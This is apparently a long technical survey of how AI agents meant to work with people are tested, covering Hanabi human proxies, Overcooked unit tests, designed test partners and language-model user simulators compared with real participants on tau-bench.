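|---|---|---|---|---|
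| Two players, first | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| Three players, first | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three players, second | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from games that no longer ended in disaster. A zero-score game adds nothing to the average, so dividing a clone's mean by the share of games it survived gives its mean in those games. For the first two-player clone that is 19.6 / 0.886, or about 22 points. The second comes to about 23, and both three-player clones to a little over 21. Those figures are close to the proxies' own averages, and in the three-player game slightly above them. (The comparison flatters the clones somewhat, since the games they survived were probably the easier ones.)

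The clones already played well as long as nothing went wrong. Because people in the recordings never lost all their lives, the clones had few examples of a team in serious trouble, and they played badly in those situations. Reinforcement learning improved their play there, but it meant that the proxies learned how to behave in trouble largely from the scoring rule rather than from human examples.

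### Do the proxies still play like people?

The simplest check was how well the proxies predicted people's moves in games kept out of training. In two-player games, the proxies' top-ranked move matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with an average of 67% for their clones. In the three-player game, the proxies matched 43% to 44% of the time, compared with 51% for the clones. Several moves are often reasonable, so Dizdarević and colleagues also measured how often the person's move was among the proxy's highest-ranked moves. In two-player games, it was in the top two 82% of the time and in the top four 95%.

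This test can catch a policy that has switched to a different code, as the 33% for unpenalised self-play shows, but it is less useful for judging whether a policy would make a believable partner. Three bad plays end a game of about 65 moves, so a model could choose well 95% of the time and still lose all its points. The clones, which predicted people best, did so in many games. It's also hard to judge 63% without knowing how often two experienced players would choose the same move. Finally, every test position came from a game between people, whereas a proxy has to play with an unfamiliar AI agent.

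The second check paired the proxies with the clones. In three-player games, one of the clones scored about 7 with copies of itself but 18.9 alongside two proxies. A version trained without the penalty scored only 6.9 in the clone's place. When two clones joined one proxy, the median score was at least 17 in every combination, though the mean was much lower because the clones still lost many games outright. The proxies and clones evidently share conventions, but this mostly confirms that the penalty worked, since the proxies began as those clones and were penalized for deviating from them. If the clones had learned some human habit incorrectly, the proxies could have the same error and still score well with them.

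The proxies were also close to people on two behavior statistics. The first measures how much a player knows about the cards it plays, from 0 (neither color nor rank) to 1 (both). It was 0.44 in the human two-player recordings and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. The second is the share of turns on which a player gives a hint when a token is available, which was 0.47 for people and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies. In the three-player game, every proxy figure was within 0.03 of the human one.

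A proxy that hoarded hints or gambled on unknown cards would have failed these comparisons, but one that used hints as a private code might have passed, because the second statistic counts hints regardless of their meaning. The researchers also did not report the same numbers for agents known to play unlike people, so we cannot tell how easy the test is to pass. Comparing statistics with people's reactions is one way to find out which ones matter. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, correlating the preferences of 241 participants with measures computed without people.

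The researchers also went through one two-player game move by move and judged that the proxies had followed H-group conventions on 88% of turns. They describe the errors as human-like, mostly cases of mixing up two conventions. That description fits some of the eight errors better than others. Three came from the same player, who failed on three consecutive turns to play a blue 3 that a hint had marked as playable. A distracted person might do that too, but a single game, annotated by the people who built the proxies, is too little evidence to establish that the errors are human-like.

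None of these checks shows how the proxies react to a strange partner, which is the situation the challenge puts them in. Their memory lets them respond to unexpected moves within a game, but they practised only with copies of themselves. A person who gets a baffling hint might grow cautious, or decide the partner is a beginner and ignore hints altogether. Whether the proxies do anything similar is unknown. Dizdarević and colleagues had not tested them with people when they published, and they say the "ultimate validation" requires such tests.

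### One run of 1,000 games

The organisers host the proxies on their own server and keep most of the recordings private, but they released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. A team that has preregistered its experiment gets a private key, which according to AH2AC2 allows one run of 1,000 games. A team that enters both the two-player and three-player versions plays 1,000 games of each. The agent sees only what a player in its position would see, and the result goes onto a public leaderboard automatically.

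These rules make it hard to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. A run of 1,000 two-player games contains about 65,000 moves, far too few for the usual kind of reinforcement learning; training the proxies themselves took 5 billion steps. Because each key works only once, a team also can't submit twenty versions and report the luckiest. But the rules also prevent outsiders from examining the proxies for faults. In Overcooked, researchers discovered how oddly some public agents behaved partly by watching and playing alongside them.

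### The leaderboard

The first entries came from the organisers. The table gives mean scores with the proxies and, for two players, the loss in predicting human moves (lower is better).

| Method | Two players: score | Two players: prediction loss | Three players: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 1.33 | not tested |
| Best response to a small-data clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
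| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| The proxies' own method, small data | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | not tested | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | not tested | 14.38 |
| Small-data clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

The winning two-player agent was trained with Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data. The method trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy. This stops the pair from developing a private code, so hints keep their plain meaning. Other-Play also uses no human data, and it prevents arbitrary choices, such as giving one color a special role. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a group of self-play agents, here 36, each at four stages of training. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, chose its moves from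 a written description of the game and played only 100 games in each setting.

Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of a small set of human games. The method used to build the proxies is an example. With over 100,000 two-player games, it produced policies that score almost 23 with copies of themselves, but with the released games it scored only 12.76 with the proxies. An agent trained with a clone built from the entire dataset scored 22.59 with them, close to the 22.76 that the proxies score with each other, but it had the advantage of learning from the same games as its test partners.

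Better prediction again did not mean better teamwork. The small-data clone was the best predictor in the table but the worst partner, while the agent trained with such a clone came second in the two-player game despite a prediction loss of 10.82.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported higher scores with the two-player proxies. Language models wrote complete Hanabi programs, tested them in self-play and revised them for up to two hours. Given no description of the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote programs that averaged 19.34, about twice DeepSeek-R1's better result. The best method was a hybrid that scored 21.75. It trained a neural network by self-play, while a second loss term, with a weight of 0.2, pulled the network toward the moves of a program that follows H-group conventions. This design resembles that of the proxies,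 except that the anchor came from a written guide to the conventions and not from recorded games.

These results come from the paper's own tests, not ordinary leaderboard entries. Chirra and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the challenge, ran dozens of policies for at least 1,024 games each, while a registered team gets only a single run. They also retested Off-Belief Learning. Four trained versions averaged 19.70, which is 1.3 points below the published entry.

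A second test partner, a rule-based program written by Hanabi players that follows the beginners' level of the H-group conventions, gave very different results. With the proxies, Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70, slightly ahead of the 18.17 scored by the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote after reading the conventions. With the rule-based partner, Off-Belief Learning scored only 5.19, about 15 points behind the 20.25 scored by Claude Fable 5.1's programs.

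Teaching the language models those conventions raised their scores with the rule-based partner by 5 to 11 points. Their scores with the proxies changed by less than 1.5 points, and two of the four models did slightly worse. This is surprising because the proxies were trained entirely on people who use H-group conventions. Those people may rely on more advanced conventions than the beginners' level covers. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have made the proxies so good at recovering from confusion that they can play well with a partner who doesn't know the conventions. In that case, scores with the proxies would be too high for agents that frustrate real players. The rule-based program could equally be too rigid, since a person who notices that hints are being misunderstood can stop relying on them.

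## The case for designed test partners instead of imitations

Off-Belief Learning did well with the Hanabi proxies but badly with a rule-based partner, so a test with one kind of partner can miss a serious weakness. More accurate proxies would only partly solve this, because even a perfect clone would behave unusually only as often as the people it copied. Suppose the partner stops playing in one game in a thousand, and an agent scores nothing in those games and 200 in all others. Its average with a perfect clone is 199.8, which beats an agent that scores 199 with everyone. A test of 300 games, about the size of the 2019 Overcooked user study, has a 74% chance of including no such game. In 100,000 games of real use, the agent will score nothing about 100 times.

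To find failures, a test must include every kind of partner at least once, however rare, whereas a test of average performance should include partners in the proportions found in real use. The Overcooked clones are especially unsuitable for finding failures because each one copies only about eight games, with the worst pairs of players left out.

### Unit tests for collaborative agents

Knott and colleagues borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where programmers write down an unusual input and check that the program gives the right output. They first listed situations in words, such as crowded counters or a partner who has just learned the game. They then turned each into one or two exact scenes in which a person with time to think would find the right response obvious. If the right response was debatable, they dropped the situation. To find cases they had missed, they watched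 trained agents and played with them in deliberately strange ways.

The suite has ten kinds of test, including these six:

| Group | Situation | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | delivers the soup |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | puts it down |
| Partner | The partner holds the same object and is closer to using it | puts its own object down |
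| Partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | moves away |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | takes over the partner's tasks |
| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | takes over the partner's tasks |

In a state test, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In a memory test, the agent must watch its partner for a while to know what to do. Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because details that shouldn't matter can change what a learned agent does. The score is the share of successes over 50 attempts.

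Knott and colleagues developed the method in the 2019 kitchens, then wrote the final test suite for four new kitchens to avoid tailoring it to familiar layouts. To check that the tests were reasonable, they ran a hand-built planner, a program that lists the jobs to be done, picks one and finds a path to it. At its most capable, it passed 86% of state tests, 95% of partner tests and 75% of memory tests. They didn't report how people do on the tests, so the claim that the answers are obvious rests on their judgment.

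### Failures that average scores miss

All the agents in the study learned by reinforcement learning and had a memory of the game so far. Some trained with one clone or one planner, others with a population of clones, planners or both. In some versions, training games started from situations in recorded human games, a technique called diverse starts. Knott and colleagues compared each agent's unit-test scores with its validation reward, which is its average score with 20 partners kept out of training.

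None of these agents scored above 65% on the unit tests. Diverse starts improved nearly all the unit-test results, but the validation reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A developer who looked only at the average validation reward would have seen no reason to use diverse starts, even though they made agents more robust. Similarly, agents trained with one planner and agents trained with one clone had almost the same validation reward, but without diverse starts the planner-trained agents did better on state tests.

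Agents trained with a population of ten clones and ten planners earned a higher validation reward than agents trained with clones alone, but their unit-test scores were about the same. This is probably because half the validation partners were clones and half were planners, the same mix the agents had trained with. The whole gain in validation reward came from one of the four kitchens.

These disagreements show that the two measures capture different things, but not which one better predicts how an agent will do with people. The unit tests give common and very rare problems equal weight, so a pass rate doesn't translate into an expected score. Knott and colleagues also warn that even a perfect pass rate wouldn't prove an agent robust, because the suite covers only the failures someone has thought of.

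They still relied on human data, recording 118 games in the new kitchens. They used these recordings to make clones for training and for half of the validation partners, and to supply the diverse starts. However, they treated the validation reward as a baseline, not as a measure of robustness.

In the unit tests, the best clone in each kitchen passed, on average, only 21% of state tests, 45% of partner tests and 29% of memory tests. Planners fitted to the same kind of human data passed 81%, 74% and 53%. Yet the average validation scores were fairly close, at 71.8 for the clones and 77.7 for the planners. If the right responses are obvious to people, the clones stop resembling people in the unusual situations that matter most for this kind of test. Slowness alone can't explain the clones' failures, because the planners were also fitted to pause on about 60% of steps.

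### Searching for awkward partners automatically

Writing tests by hand is slow. A partner could instead be trained to make the agent score as badly as possible, but in Overcooked it could do this by standing at the serving area and blocking every delivery. No agent could do well with such a partner, so the test would reveal nothing about the agent. Knott and colleagues left this problem open.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require a difficult test partner to be a best response to at least one possible teammate. They train the partner to score well with a helper policy, and adjust the helper so that the partner learns habits that make the agent under test score poorly. Suppose two players score only if they choose the same option, and the agent always chooses A. The search can produce a partner that has learned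 to choose B, which is reasonable behavior with a different teammate. The agent's failure then points to something it could learn. But the helper need not resemble a person, so the search may find conventions that no person would use. The search is also designed to find competent partners, so researchers would probably still need hand-written tests for a partner who has walked away.

### How ZSC-Eval builds and selects partners

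Wang and colleagues design rewards instead of scenes. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, trains each test partner for the ordinary game score plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

partner's reward = game reward + Σ (weight of event × whether it occurred)

In Overcooked, for example, the weight for taking an onion from the dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10. A partner with a weight of −20 for onions and 10 for dishes should leave the onions to its teammate. At most three events can have nonzero weights, which rules out some very strange behavior. The partner's reward also includes the game reward, to discourage sabotage. The partner trains alongside a teammate that receives only the game reward, so each run produces both a partner and an approximate best response to it. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs that couldn't deliver any soup, which left up to 194 candidates per kitchen.

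*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives this approach some theoretical support. It proves that any fixed policy is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward function, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. A search over rewards can therefore, in principle, reach any fixed style of play. The result doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner, and a search over weights for a few events covers only a small part of the possible rewards.

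The second step removes redundant partners. A partner who stands still and one who moves at random look very different, but the best response to both is to do all the work. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses instead of the partners. They count how often each event happens when a best response plays with its partner, and write the counts as a vector θ. The similarity of two best responses is the product θᵢ · θⱼ, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities. For two partners this is

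(θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

Suppose there are only two events, placing an onion and delivering a soup, and the best response to the first partner has counts of (3, 0). If the best response to the second partner also has (3, 0), the determinant is 0, because the second partner requires nothing new. If it has (2, 1), the determinant is 9, and with (0, 3) it is 81. The toolkit samples many sets, favoring those with large determinants, and keeps the best. It also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, for a total of 20 or 30 partners per kitchen.

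The determinant has two odd properties as a measure of diversity. It increases with event counts, so it favors best responses that produce many events as well as ones that differ from each other. It is also always zero when a set has more partners than there are kinds of event. Selecting partners by determinant may not matter much in practice. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that learn to coordinate during play, found that the relative results of its agent and the three best alternatives stayed stable when randomly chosen partners replaced a set selected by determinant.

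### Scoring against what was possible

An average score gives too much weight to strong partners, because there are more points to win or lose with them. Wang and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score with each partner μ by the score of that partner's best response:

best-response proximity = J(π, μ) / J(BR(μ), μ)

The gold-standard agent in the 2019 study served a similar purpose for a single clone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best response scores 40 with a weak partner and 200 with a strong one:

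| | Weak partner | Strong partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, score | 36 | 120 | 78 |
| Agent B, score | 10 | 150 | 80 |
| Agent A, fraction of best response | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Agent B, fraction of best response | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Agent B has the higher average score, but it misses most of what it could have achieved with the weak partner. Agent A is clearly better by the fraction. The denominator is the score of the best response found in training, so if training finds a poor one, every agent looks better than it is.

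Wang and colleagues combine the fractions using the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes the result more stable but is a strange choice for a test meant to cover awkward partners. An agent that scores 0 with five of 20 partners and 0.9 with the other 15 has an ordinary mean of 0.675 but an interquartile mean of 0.9. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) also reports each agent's score with its worst partner. In Overcooked, that score was zero for agents trained with a population of self-play partners, whether or not the population included earlier versions of those partners.

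Even so, the methods that Wang and colleagues tested shared a weakness. Agents achieved a smaller fraction of what was possible with the more skilled half of the test partners than with the less skilled half, and training with a larger population helped less with the skilled partners.

### The charges against cloned proxies

Wang and colleagues accept that cloned proxies are reproducible and differ from an agent's training partners. They object that the proxies have little diversity, don't match the people an agent will meet in deployment, and are hard to extend to new settings.

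The first two objections rest on work by Yu and colleagues, who compared games played by the 2019 clones with recorded human games in three kitchens. They calculated each player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. The clones' games covered only part of the range found in the human games. This is direct evidence that those clones were too uniform, though it comes from two statistics and very simple models. The Hanabi proxies learned from far more data, but they too represent a narrow group of players.

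The third objection is largely practical. The 2019 clones work only in kitchens with onions, so Yu and colleagues couldn't use them in two new kitchens that also had tomatoes, and training new clones would have required new recordings of people. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, applied their method to a simulated football game without any human data. In a scenario with three attackers, a self-play agent reached 0.20 of the best response's performance, while six other methods reached between 0.66 and 0.81.

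A designed partner can expose an agent's failure to adapt, as happened in one of the tomato kitchens. Onion and tomato soups earn the same reward there, but tomatoes take more walking, and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Agents from three existing methods had learned to cook only onions. With a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, they scored between 16 and 23 because they kept adding onions to its soups. An agent that Yu and colleagues had trained with partners of varied preferences scored 278. With the cloned proxies in Coordination Ring, however, that agent scored 160, about the same as the better of the existing methods.

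### Who chooses the behaviors?

Somebody has to decide which behaviors to reward or script, and people may not behave in those ways. Yu and colleagues also tested the four agents with 12 people in the tomato kitchen. When asked to score as high as possible, people averaged 319 points with the agent trained for varied preferences and 322 to 336 with the others. The agent trained for varied preferences no longer had the large advantage it had with the scripted partner, perhaps because people who want a high score cook onions or adapt to the agent.

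The scripted partner had still exposed a real weakness in the other agents. In the same games, the agent trained for varied preferences added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, while the others never did. Participants who had first played without having to maximize their score generally considered it the best partner in that kitchen. However, people who were trying to win lost far fewer points because of this weakness than the scripted test had suggested.

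Wang and colleagues concede that "event-based rewards may not fully represent deployment-time partners" and that choosing the events requires a thorough understanding of the task. In their Overcooked settings, for example, they gave no weight to putting objects on counters, so no partner had a direct reason to clutter the kitchen, although cluttered counters were already known to confuse agents. Some of the selected partners still used the counters a good deal. Scripted teachers in reward learning also depend on a designer's choices.

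Designed partners can also favor agents that trained with similar ones, just as clones can. Yu and colleagues' method builds its training partners much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, and it came first in 48% of the benchmark's Overcooked rankings, more often than any other method. Part of that lead may come from familiarity, a problem that Wang and colleagues point out in tests with self-play partners, though they checked their own rankings against games with people in two kitchens.

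A reward may also fail to produce the intended behavior. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model describe different kinds of player, then write either a program that plays that way or a reward function for training such a player. The same model judged recordings of the games and found the intended behavior in 66% of games with the programs but only 43% with the reward-trained players. This result is a reason to check what a partner actually does, although these rewards were not ZSC-Eval's event weights. Using a language model this way also means that the model, rather than the designer, determines which players count as plausible. Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents only with synthetic partners.

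Some researchers combine methods so that their tests depend less on any one designer's choices. *ROTATE* (2025) uses test partners trained through self-play with added rewards, partners trained to require different best responses, and hand-written programs. On average, an agent trained for one of these partners did much worse with the others, so the set tests different skills. Hand-written partners may add difficulties that trained ones lack. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents did moderately better with unfamiliar trained partners than with hand-written ones.

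*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* gives its partners delayed reactions and limited perception, based on measurements of people, instead of rewarding chosen behaviors, on the grounds that such rewards encode "designer bias". The partners pursue the ordinary score in a spacecraft-landing game. The limits brought them closer to 20 human players in solo play, at a statistical distance of 4.12, compared with 7.41 for unconstrained agents. Two halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. A coverage test needs the full variety of human play, however, and the constrained partners varied less than people in some respects. For example, the standard deviation of how long they held down the main engine was 49 milliseconds, compared with 171 for the human players.

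## The case for real people as the final test: evidence from simulated users

A good score with a clone or a designed partner shows that the agent can handle that partner, but showing that it can handle people takes separate evidence. This is the main argument for making real people the final test. User studies in games are too small to measure how much a substitute partner distorts the results. The largest direct comparisons come from research on conversational agents, where language models often play the user. Researchers have kept an AI agent and its tasks the same, replaced the simulated user with hundreds of people, and compared the results.

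### Prompted and trained simulators

Most researchers make a user simulator by prompting an assistant model to act as a user with a certain goal, which requires no human data. But developers train assistants to write complete, polite and well-organized messages, whereas real users often type a few careless words and add the rest later. Other researchers train a model on real users' messages. This is behavior cloning, where the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the user's next message.

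In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator called UserLM on WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. After removing near-duplicates (one template accounted for 81,196 conversations), they had 384,336 conversations. They kept about a tenth of the users out of training. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. UserLM learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply.

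UserLM is a goal-conditioned human model, a proxy that receives a goal and predicts what a person pursuing it would do. Without a goal, researchers can't direct the simulator to a particular task, but it tends to repeat a complete description, so the goal summaries had to be fairly vague.

Naous and colleagues measured how well UserLM predicts people by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely word fragments. On a separate collection of conversations, the larger version, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model outside the UserLM family. They also ran six tests of whether a simulator acts like a user, each scored out of 100.

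| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal (lower is better) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Looks human-written to a detector of AI text | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Stays in the role of user | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticks to the original goal | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

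In the test of staying in role, a model plays a user who has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o answered as an assistant would about 61% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker assistant, did so only 20% of the time, so a better assistant isn't necessarily a better user simulator.

Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant. The simulated user brought it 65 tasks, ten times each. The tasks were math word problems and short pieces of Python code, so a program could check the answers. GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people took part in this test, so there was no human score to compare it with.

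### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, collected such scores with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent can look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database. The customer follows written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state.

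A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the role, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three different groups of people each covered all 165 tasks. A language model screened out conversations in which the participant had played the role carelessly, so the human results leave out some of the least cooperative partners, as the Overcooked recordings did.

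They compared these people with 31 simulators. Of these, 27 were general-purpose models, including GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1, Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The other four were models fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human, among them UserLM-8b. Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 on the User-Sim Index, the average of six parts:

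- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages;
- information pattern, or how much the user reveals and how early;
- clarification, which covers expressions of doubt and requests for explanation;
- reaction to errors, such as annoyance, accusations and changes of plan;
- task outcomes, or whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people on tasks of similar difficulty;
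- ratings, or whether the simulator's survey answers about the agent match people's.

The first four parts come from simple counts. If a behavior has frequency M in the simulator's messages and H in people's, the score for that behavior is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The formula compares averages, so a simulator that is polite in 15% of its messages in every conversation would match a population in which a few people are always polite and the rest never are.

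The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups of people with one another. The simulators fell furthest short on communication style, where the best of them scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name and postal code, and for the order number if the customer had it. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to complete the return, compared with three for GPT-4o.

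The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulators volunteer information, go along with the agent's mistakes and rarely act impatient.

These success rates depend on the database check, which often disagreed with the participants. When the check recorded a failure, people considered the task successful 70.6% of the time. When it recorded a success, they reported failure or only partial success 33% of the time. Neither measure is clearly better, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, and a database check can't measure how well the agent handled an impossible request. Even with real people as the final test, it is therefore unclear whether to judge success by whether their goals were met or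 by their opinions.

### A harder simulator is not necessarily a more realistic one

UserLM-8b was a harder test for GPT-4o, whose score fell by 17 points, but on τ-bench it was less like people than most general-purpose models were. It scored 62.0 on the index, and 21 of the 27 general-purpose models scored higher.

The agent succeeded less often with each of the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions, and cite the simulators' low index scores as support. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Its messages also averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. However, only two simulators scored higher than UserLM-8b for their reactions to errors.

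An agent can fail because the simulated user is vague or impatient in the way people are, or because the simulator forgets part of the task, gives a wrong number or confuses its role. Both make the test harder, but a developer learns about real users only from the first. A low success rate is therefore not evidence that the simulator is realistic unless the agent has a similar success rate with real people and fails for similar reasons.

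GPT-4o's fall from 74.6% to 57.4% is open to the same doubt. The assistant's score fell from 85% to 46% on math problems, but only from 70% to 63% on programming tasks. The overall averages imply that about a third of the tasks were math problems, so math accounts for about 12 of the 17 points lost. Solving these problems requires all the information in them, but UserLM-8b revealed on average only 76.5% of it, compared with 97.1% for the GPT-4o simulator. Real users forget things too, but someone who wanted the answer would probably supply a missing detail sooner or later.

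Some of the difficulty also came from rules that Naous and colleagues added for this experiment. They discarded any message from UserLM-8b longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem and leave no reason for a conversation. They also prevented it from ending the conversation, repeating itself word for word, or starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here". They say the raw output of such a small model wasn't good enough. The rules may be reasonable, but they make it harder to attribute the lower score to what UserLM learned from people.

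In 43.8% of its conversations, UserLM-8b added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as a particular function name or a ban on certain built-in commands. The GPT-4o simulator did so in 1.1%. Naous and colleagues regard this as realistic variety. Users do have such preferences, but the marking program checks the original task, so an assistant that follows an added requirement might lose credit.

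The τ-bench results also don't show how well trained simulators perform in general. UserLM learned from open-ended chats with a one-line goal, whereas τ-bench gives it a detailed script with names, order numbers and fallback options. A model trained on customer-service conversations might do much better. Zhou and colleagues needed their own recordings for the comparison, so they didn't fine-tune a simulator on them, but they recommend trying this with separately collected data.

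### An average can match while the details don't

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also used τ-bench in *Lost in Simulation*, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer, across all 115 shopping tasks.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

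The agent's score varied by almost 9 points although the agent hadn't changed. Developers who test with different simulators therefore can't compare their results unless their agents' scores differ by much more than that.

To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level, so the simulated success rate for these 18 tasks was 50%. They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks.

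With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than 5 points below the simulated rate. The overall gap was this small because errors in opposite directions largely canceled out. Within a difficulty level, the average difference was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, while on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

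Part of this gap arises because Seshadri and colleagues used the same simulated runs to select tasks at each difficulty level and to judge the simulator. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 20% still has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% level. The agent would then seem to do better with people than with the simulator, even if the simulator were perfect. Each level has only three tasks, so a few such misplacements matter. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. Chance in the task selection has less effect on comparisons between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks.

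The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks when the customers were White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, and on 39.4% when they were Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups.

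The simulated success rate of 50% almost exactly matched the first group's and was more than 10 points too high for the second. A developer relying on the simulator would not have known that the agent served one group much worse. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya.

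Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulators but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulators and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on how the agent carries out clear requests, and might overlook its trouble with users who misunderstand something or leave out part of a request.

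The test may have caused some of these human errors, because the participants were paid to act out someone else's shopping problem. A person who actually wants a larger water bottle is less likely to forget to ask for it. Recruited participants are therefore also a substitute for an agent's eventual users, although a closer one than a language model.

### Better prompts and newer simulators

Telling a simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the simulated success rates moved closer to those of Indian, Kenyan and African American participants, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. They also gave the simulator a typical name and a home city from each country, which reduced the average gap for Indians by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

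Zhou and colleagues tried a longer prompt on 50 tasks. They instructed GPT-5-mini, the simulator, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the simulator showed less emotion. The simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

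New ways of training simulators may work better. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to match a user's underlying attitude and emotion as well as the words of the response. But a version trained on opinions scored 46.9 on τ-bench, the lowest of the 31 simulators. The τ-bench tasks were probably even further from its training material than from UserLM's, since reacting to a news post has little in common with returning an air purifier.

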